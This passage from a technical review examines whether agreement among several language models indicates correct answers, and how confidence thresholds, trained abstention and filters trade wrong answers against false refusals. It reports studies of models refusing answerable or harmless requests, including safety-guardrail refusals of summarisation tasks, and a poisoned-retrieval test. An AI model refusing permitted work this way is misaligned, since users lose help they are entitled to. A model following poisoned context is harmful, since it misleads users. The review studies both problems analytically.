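The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also oddly low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85% on MMLU-Pro in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Both tests are normally multiple choice, but several of the GPQA answers that Liu quotes are free text, such as a sentence giving two pH values, so the models may not have seen the options. If so, some questions were accidentally incomplete, and the panel was still unanimous on nearly half of the MMLU-Pro questions.

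### How often a whole panel makes the same mistake

No agreement threshold can catch an error that every model makes in the same way. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens, using four quantities:

- M is the number of models.
- a is their average accuracy.
- ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions.
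- s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other failing models also tend to give.

The chance that all M models give the same wrong answer is

sᴹ × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), multiplied over j = 0 to M − 1

where k = 1/ρ − 1. The product is the chance that every model is wrong. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, and that models fail independently on questions of equal difficulty. The factor sᴹ is the chance that all the wrong answers coincide.

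In a hypothetical panel of three models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, k is 1. The first model is wrong 30% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 1.3/2 = 65% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is also wrong 2.3/3 ≈ 77% of the time. All three are wrong on about 15% of questions. If s is 0.5, they all give the same wrong answer in an eighth of those cases, or 1.9% of all questions.

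| Invented panel | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous and right | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, s = 0.5 | 0.3% | 34.3% | 99.0% |
| ρ = 0.5, s = 0.5 | 1.9% | 53.6% | 96.6% |
| ρ = 0.5, s = 1 | 15.0% | 53.6% | 78.2% |

The last row shows what might happen if every model that fails is following the same misleading passage. Adding models would help little. Going from three to five would cut unanimous errors only from 15.0% to 10.6% when s is 1, compared with 1.9% to 0.3% when s is 0.5. Even with a misleading passage, s may be lower than 1, since 63% of the answers Setiawan's small models gave in that condition repeated the planted falsehood.

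The formula's predictions were close to the panel's results on most tests but not on MMLU-Pro. It predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions there, but the panel made them on 14%. The wrong answers on that test were split among several common choices instead of concentrated on one. When Liu replaced sᴹ with a sum of similar terms, one for each common wrong answer, the prediction fell to 15.5%. A designer needs a few hundred questions with known answers to measure the formula's inputs.

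### How far models from different companies share errors

Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation ρ, but not to zero. In Liu's tests, the average correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates errors specific to one model from errors that arise because a task is hard for all of them. Mixing models removes only the errors specific to one model.

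*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of models on public leaderboards. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the study covered more than 350 models, and when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On one of the leaderboards, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. Replacing the models on a panel with more accurate ones may therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining errors overlap more.

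*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model were both wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those. The rate expected by chance was 27% to 38%, given how often each model picked each letter. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7.

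Some agreement between models comes from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. A designer can reduce this source of false agreement by giving each model the options in a different order.

Faulty answer keys can also make shared errors look more common than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. For six of these questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

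Even when models from different families have less correlated errors, the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

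Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces that share to 5.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A designer should therefore not accept a much weaker model just because it comes from another company.

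Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models on a panel fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two fail together on a quarter. All three might fail on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. Or exactly two might fail on three quarters of the questions, with none failing on the rest. Every pair has the same statistics in both cases, but all three models fail together only in the first.

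Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all of them failed on 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% predicted from pairwise correlations. The result most relevant to missing context came from 79 GPQA questions. With the answer options included, the models never all failed on the same question, but when Chen removed the options, they all failed on 10. Models can therefore fail together when a question offers less guidance, but if their wrong answers differ, a check on agreement could still catch the failure.

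### When every model reads the same passages

Models with different training can still agree because they were given the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a test in which all the retrieved passages had been poisoned with false information. Three models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. The paper concludes that agreement over a shared context measures whether the context is consistent, not whether it is true. The case is extreme because a real search will often return some accurate passages too.

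Missing evidence may have the opposite effect, because it gives the models no common answer to follow. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) tested an ensemble on questions whose passages they had replaced. The ensemble was five variants of one base model, each with a small set of added weights trained under different settings, so it was less diverse than a panel of models from different companies.

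The system records the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives to each answer. It answers only if one answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer. For example, if all five variants give "Paris" at least 55%, and none gives another answer more than 35%, the system answers "Paris". If one variant instead gives "Lyon" 50% and "Paris" 40%, the system doesn't answer.

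The table shows how well different scores separated replaced evidence from the original, measured by AUROC with Gemma 2 9B as the base model. The evidence was passages in the first two datasets and a supporting fact in OpenBookQA. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best AUROC on each dataset.

| Dataset | Base model alone | One trained variant, with simulated variation | Five variants, averaged | Five variants, lowest probability |
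|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.754 | 0.828 | 0.854 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA, with passages | 0.697 | 0.694 | 0.723 | 0.882 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.638 | 0.642 | 0.767 | 0.781 |

The ensemble detected replaced evidence better than the base model on all three. But on CoQA, much of the gain came from the extra training, since a single trained variant also did well. The results were less consistent with other base models. With Qwen2.5 7B, a measure of disagreement based on averaging did better than the lowest probability, and with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a score from a single model did slightly better.

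The Gemma system answered 47.6% of CoQA questions when given the right passage and 3.6% when the passage was replaced. Manchingal and colleagues also set a threshold on the averaged ensemble so that it answered the same share of questions when given the right passage. With replaced passages, the ensemble then answered more than twice as many questions as the Gemma system. The Gemma system's rule is cautious, though, since it refused more than half of the questions even with the right passage.

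On OpenBookQA, a simpler version of the rule still answered 65% to 71% of questions after the researchers replaced the supporting fact, compared with 87% to 92% before. Its answers stayed accurate, probably because the models had already learned the science in training. An ensemble can therefore agree on a right answer without getting it from the context.

Ambiguous and incomplete requests may be harder for a panel to detect. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on answering questions within conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.79 on unanswerable questions and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.24, so a panel containing both would probably disagree on many of them. On underspecified questions, all the listed models scored between 0.32 and 0.37. The competition's organisers observed that models tend to settle on a plausible reading that nothing in the conversation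 supports. If every model on a panel assumes that a question about *Casino Royale* means the 2006 film, their agreement will not reveal the ambiguity.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

A system can test a unanimous answer by looking for evidence against it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this in *Unanimously Wrong* with a medical system that samples eight answers from one model. Because the answers come from the same model, they are less independent than the votes of Liu's panel. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents about the disagreement and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

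With Qwen3 8B, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, 79.0% of unanimous first-round answers were wrong. Later agreement was less reliable on MedQA, where 58.2% of the answers settled in the fourth round were wrong. One reason may be that the later prompts showed the model its previous answers and told it to answer with less uncertainty, which encourages agreement whether or not the answer is right.

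The challenge works in three steps:

1. The model writes search queries for evidence that might contradict the unanimous answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents, under an instruction to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The answer fails the test if it no longer has a majority.

On MedQA, the challenge overturned 14.0% of the wrong majority answers and 4.2% of the right ones. The challenge documents caused nearly all of these changes. The instruction to reconsider changed none of the 746 majority answers on its own, and unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers. With a neutral instruction, the challenge documents still overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

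The test is a weak rule for refusing. Refusing whenever an answer failed the test would have prevented 14 wrong answers but lost about 27 right ones, because far more answers were right than wrong. The error rate among the remaining answers would have fallen only from 13.4% to about 12.2%. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more often, including 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers and up to 28.3% of its right ones.

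Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the eight votes. They expected samples that shared a misconception to justify it in different ways, so they extracted each sample's concluding claims and had another model judge whether the claims supported one another. These judgments separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA, not much better than chance. The share of the eight new answers that kept the original choice had an AUROC of 0.642, and combining the two signals raised it to 0.685.

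They then used the combined score to set a threshold meant to keep errors below 15%. On average, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. Refusing the rest prevents about 8 wrong answers and loses about 36 right ones per 100 unanimous questions. With more calibration data, the system could answer 89.2% within the same limit. The challenge takes a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers.

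### What agreement and disagreement justify

A panel of models could agree on "CERN" with either of the room 404 passages. If the models are given the passage that places the room at CERN, their agreement reflects a clear but false source. They may also agree when given the passage about mistyped addresses, because they all learned the myth in training. Agreement therefore shows only that the context and the models' training together favour one answer, not that the context is true or even sufficient.

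A system can make agreement more informative by changing what the models read. It can ask the question again without the passages, and if the panel gives the same answer, the answer may have come from memory. It can also have the models answer from different passages. *TriShieldRAG* favours this approach and cites RobustRAG, which gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Agreement then means that several passages support the answer, though they may all repeat the same false claim. Separating passages also fails when the answer requires combining them, as with the passages on who directed *Parasite* and when Bong was born.

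Another check that needs no answer key is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues show each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For the dog owner's request, a system could ask whether the dog weighs at least 10 kg and, separately, whether it weighs less. If the models accept both claims, they are guessing. But the check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In an example from the paper, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the check catches 6 shared errors and misses 4.

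Disagreement is a reason to withhold an answer for the moment, but it doesn't show that information is missing. Liu's panel disagreed on 20 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, although the problems were complete. The most common answer was right on 11 of those 20, so refusing them all would have caused 11 false refusals.

The evidence better supports using disagreement to trigger further work. Liu tested a four-model cascade that accepts an answer if two models agree and otherwise runs all four. It matched the accuracy of always running all four on five tests, with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which measures the probability a second model assigns to the wording of the first model's answer. If that probability is low enough, the system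 passes the request to a stronger model.

The system should still check the context before it calls a stronger model, since a panel of models may disagree about a dog's dose only because each one has assumed a different weight.

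## What stricter thresholds do in practice

A designer who wants fewer wrong answers can tell a model to answer only when its confidence is above a stated level, train it to abstain more often, or leave it unchanged and block its least certain answers. How well each method works depends on how closely the system follows the threshold and which answers it withholds.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

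A model can only obey a threshold if its confidence affects its decision to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they had rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had four phases:

1. The model picked an option and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, which they calibrated on other questions.
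2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered the model's internal confidence and measured how often it then abstained.
4. The prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100% and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, when it had the option to abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did. Per 100 questions, the option to abstain prevented about 23 wrong answers but also lost about 34 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does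 good.

The third phase required access to a model's internal states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They compared its hidden state on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with that on 25 where it favoured an answer only slightly. Adding the difference to the hidden state on new questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision. However, the researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model favoured answering over abstaining, so the difference may also reflect an inclination to abstain that is separate from confidence.

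With the stricter threshold, the model answered 33.5% of questions instead of 93%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 30 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones, so the additional refusals were barely targeted at questions it would have gotten wrong.

In the fourth phase, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. For GPT-4o, the threshold T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

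T = 1.80c − 97.6

where c is its confidence in per cent. For an obedient model, T would equal c. By this formula, GPT-4o needs a confidence of about 82% to have an even chance of answering when the stated threshold is 50%, and about 96% when it is 75%.

The multiplier is the weight a model gives its own confidence divided by the weight it gives the stated threshold. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.49 for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, and 0.66 for Gemma.

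*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. A model that followed the threshold would never have abstained, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

Gemma's result also depends on the prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The experiment shows that models use their confidence when they do abstain, but a designer can't assume that stating a threshold will make a particular model abstain.

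### When the wording matters more than the number

Moon tested smaller models on short factual questions without answer options. The 12 models were four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompts stated the threshold in the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed, and some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rates.

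| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, while a higher threshold had no effect or slightly reduced it. Models were also sometimes inconsistent, refusing a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model.

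A model might ignore a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right, so Moon also stated that chance in the prompt. Even then, the models averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

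These results differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues partly because Kumaran's team used larger models, offered abstention as a numbered option and told the models to rate their confidence first. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold rose. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, since two 32-billion-parameter models in Moon's study hardly responded to the threshold either.

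A designer can instead tell the model how each response will be scored. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. To maximize its expected score, a model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also asked models to state their confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

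The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each refusal, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see how many refusals were false. They compared I-CALM with a prompt that simply allowed the model to say "I don't know", and with an external filter that released the answers with the highest stated confidence until it matched I-CALM's coverage. The false refusals in the table are calculated from the published rates.

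| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong answers, share of those given | False refusals per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to refuse | 29.0% | 22.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | Filter | 56.4% | 32.3% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to refuse | 70.4% | 32.5% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Filter | 70.6% | 33.0% | 8 |
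| Llama 3 8B | Permission to refuse | 0.2% | 12.1% | About 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Filter | 44.7% | 57.1% | 11 |

The same permission to refuse led Llama to refuse nearly every question and Gemini to refuse less than a third. I-CALM avoided the worst of these false refusals, but none of the three models followed the payoffs, which favored answering only when the answer had at least a 70% chance of being right. Answers that met this threshold would have been wrong at most about 30% of the time, and all three models were wrong more often than that. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 34 points per 100 questions with I-CALM, about 45 with simple permission to refuse, and 40 by refusing every question.

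Changing the payoffs confirmed that the model wasn't calculating a threshold from them. In a separate test with the original payoffs, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which implies a threshold of 99.4%, the error rate was 42.5%. Raising the reward for a refusal to 40 points lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but a model that followed those payoffs would have refused every question.

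### Training the model or filtering its answers

An external filter can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon had the 12 models answer every question, estimated the chance that each answer was right, and released only the answers above the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the filter released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 29%, 18% and 11% of those answers were wrong. With the extra line in the prompt, the models answered 7% to 9% of the questions at all three thresholds, and 16% to 19% of those answers were wrong. The filter had an advantage because it used graded answers to the same set of questions, which a designer would not have for future requests.

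A model can also be trained to refuse on its own, without a separate filter. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with filtering, using Qwen3 14B and thresholds (t) of 65% and 85%. They trained the model with reinforcement learning in which a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and a refusal 0. For one filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and used 500 graded questions to convert its reply into a probability. Another filter, the learned selector, was a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to tell right ones from wrong ones.

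The table gives averages over the two thresholds. The trained model is the best-scoring of four versions.

| Method | TriviaQA, coverage | TriviaQA, wrong answers | NQ-Open, coverage | NQ-Open, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter on the model's own judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
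| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The learned selector let through about 26 right answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, compared with 16 for the simpler filter, and both let through about the same number of wrong ones. A better selector can therefore reduce false refusals without allowing more errors.

Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% also cut the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%, while the trained model's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points. The training method may help explain the smaller drop. For each question, reinforcement learning compares the rewards of several attempts. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so the threshold affects what the model learns from a question only if at least one attempt is a refusal.

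On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than refusing all the questions. The researchers had calibrated the filters on TriviaQA, so the filters' probabilities didn't suit the new questions. Moon saw the same problem on PopQA, where a filter calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse than refusing everything at a threshold of 75%. Exact-match grading may also explain part of the poor result on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies from both datasets and found 40 that the grader had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting these raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to close to zero, the score for refusing everything.

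### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A system can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage (the share of questions answered) constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They trained each model to abstain, measured its coverage, and then adjusted an external filter to match it.

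The training methods were R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. R-Tuning uses examples labelled by whether the model knows the answer. TruthRL rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores refusals in between. UCPO adjusts the rewards during training. The researchers also tried training a model only for accuracy and then filtering its answers. The filters in the table use a classifier that reads the model's hidden state. Each figure is an average over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

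| Training method | Coverage | Wrong answers, trained to abstain | Wrong answers, original model with filter | Wrong answers, trained for accuracy, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only method that did better than a filter on the original model. To explain its advantage, Zhang and colleagues separated the errors avoided by withholding answers from those avoided by correcting them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects 5 of those 16, 11 errors remain and the rate falls to 16%.

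On average, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL refused wrongly. For a filter based on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL did better because it had also learned to answer more questions correctly. An ordinary model trained for accuracy could match it when combined with a filter.

Filtering also makes the system easier to adjust, because a designer who wants a stricter system only has to change the threshold. Without a filter, the designer might have to retrain the model several times and still not make it strict enough. When retrained with three different rewards for refusing, TruthRL varied in coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

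Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds, and at a 75% threshold it answered about 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 93%. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that changing how readily a model abstains can also affect its safety refusals.

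### Combining an instruction with a filter

The filters above judge answers from memory. When the answer should come from documents, a filter can also compare it with the context. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, calculated a score for lack of support:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

Here A is the agreement between three samples, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the context. The filter blocked the answer if S was above 0.55. Hintsanen compared this filter, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and the two together.

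The test had 50 questions. Ten had enough context, and the other 40 had missing evidence, conflicting sources, passages on the right subject that lacked the answer, or instructions that pressed the model to answer anyway. The table gives counts for two of the three models tested, all older OpenAI models.

| Model | Safeguard | Questions answered | Wrong or unsupported answers | Refusals with enough context |
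|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Filter | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Filter | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both | 11 | 2 | 0 |

The filter missed most of the conflicts between sources. GPT-4o tended to pick one source and keep repeating its answer, so all three signals were high enough to keep S below the limit. For example, A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26 give S = 0.54, just below the limit. The instruction caught these conflicts but made GPT-4o refuse one question it had enough context to answer.

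For GPT-4o, the filter gave no benefit beyond the instruction. It was more useful for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably. On another 100 questions with no context at all, the instruction alone made GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain on 62, while the filter blocked every answer. But this test counted every answer as an error, including any correct answers based on the model's training. The main test had only ten answerable questions, so refusing one of them changes the false refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

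### Measured false refusals

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives an example of a false refusal. A user asks whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage provided, a court may excuse someone who can't consider the case impartially. This is enough to answer no, but one model reply called the context insufficient. A model can easily make this mistake if it looks for a sentence that answers the question directly.

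Instructions to be careful can make models refuse questions they have the evidence to answer. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that small models told to refuse legal questions when the context was insufficient often refused even when the evidence was there. Without the instruction, they answered almost all of these questions, so they had been able to use the evidence. But they also no longer refused reliably when the context was insufficient.

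Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals change as a model gets more context in *Beyond Case Law*. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law that each required two linked documents. For example, one question is whether the openings on a floor cover more than a thirtieth of its area. One document sets that limit, but only the other defines how to measure the floor area. The models answered with neither document, with only the first, and with both, and could always choose an option to abstain.

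| Model | No documents: wrong | No documents: refused | One document: answered anyway | Both documents: wrong | Both documents: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 25.6% | 16.0% | 47.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 30.5% | 4.4% | 57.0% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 14.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.5% | 13.0% | 45.6% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 1.3% | 13.4% |

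GPT-4o refused almost as often with both documents as with neither. Chae and colleagues conclude that it was too cautious and sometimes suppressed valid reasoning. The comparison with Qwen3 32B suggests another explanation. With both documents, GPT-4o answered 85.2% of questions correctly and Qwen3 32B 86.1%, a difference of less than one question per 100, but GPT-4o gave about eight fewer wrong answers per 100. If the same questions are hard for both models, most of GPT-4o's extra refusals replaced wrong answers. To check this, the researchers would have had to make GPT-4o answer the questions it refused. GPT-4o had also helped to write the questions, which may have made them easier for it.

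Some answers in the "answered anyway" column, which were given with only one document, were probably correct, because GPT-4o answered 66.6% of the questions correctly without any documents. Even when an answer is correct, a fire-safety inspector would want to see the missing rule.

One system can refuse too much on one task and too little on another. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices and offers to app developers. The model refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarise emails, news and other texts (18.4%), while three other small models refused none. Yet it confidently answered 69.1% of questions based on a false premise. A stricter threshold for the whole system might reduce the invented answers but would not prevent the needless refusals. Those refusals probably came from the model's safety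 guardrails, since the requests included the texts to summarise. Apple's more permissive guardrail setting made almost no difference.

### What users notice

A user can see when a system refuses, and can then reword the request or look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong answer. Pandey and colleagues examined 3,019 of the Apple model's confident answers, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Classifiers using these features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57, so the style of a reply gives almost no warning to a user who doesn't know the answer. The test had no human participants, and someone who knows the subject could recognise errors that the classifiers missed.

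If users notice refusals more readily than errors, they will complain about refusals more often, even when the errors do more harm. A designer who relies on complaints may then set the threshold too low. Errors that users discover later could have the opposite effect, because users may stop trusting the system's other answers.

Moon, Terven and colleagues, and Zong and colleagues all gave refusals a fixed score. A designer could estimate how much trouble refusals actually cause by recording how often users supply the missing information, search for the answer themselves or give up. The designer could also check a sample of the answered requests for errors that nobody reported.

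### Guessing rates of current models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess when they don't know a fact. If W is the number of wrong answers and R the number of refusals, the rate is roughly

W / (W + R)

Right answers don't count toward the rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

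These differences are large, but the rate alone can't show whether a model makes false refusals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it becomes more cautious and also refuses 30 of the questions it had answered correctly, its rate falls to 10/70, or 14%. That looks like an improvement, but the model gives just as many wrong answers as before and 30 fewer correct ones.

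The rate also doesn't measure how often users receive wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10%. Both give 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but the second gives 50 fewer correct answers.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could therefore come from accurately distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't, from refusing many questions it could have answered, or from both. Making it guess after every refusal, as Zong and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations. The firm's test also covers facts that a model has to recall, so a designer whose system works from documents would need to test it on complete and incomplete versions of the same files.
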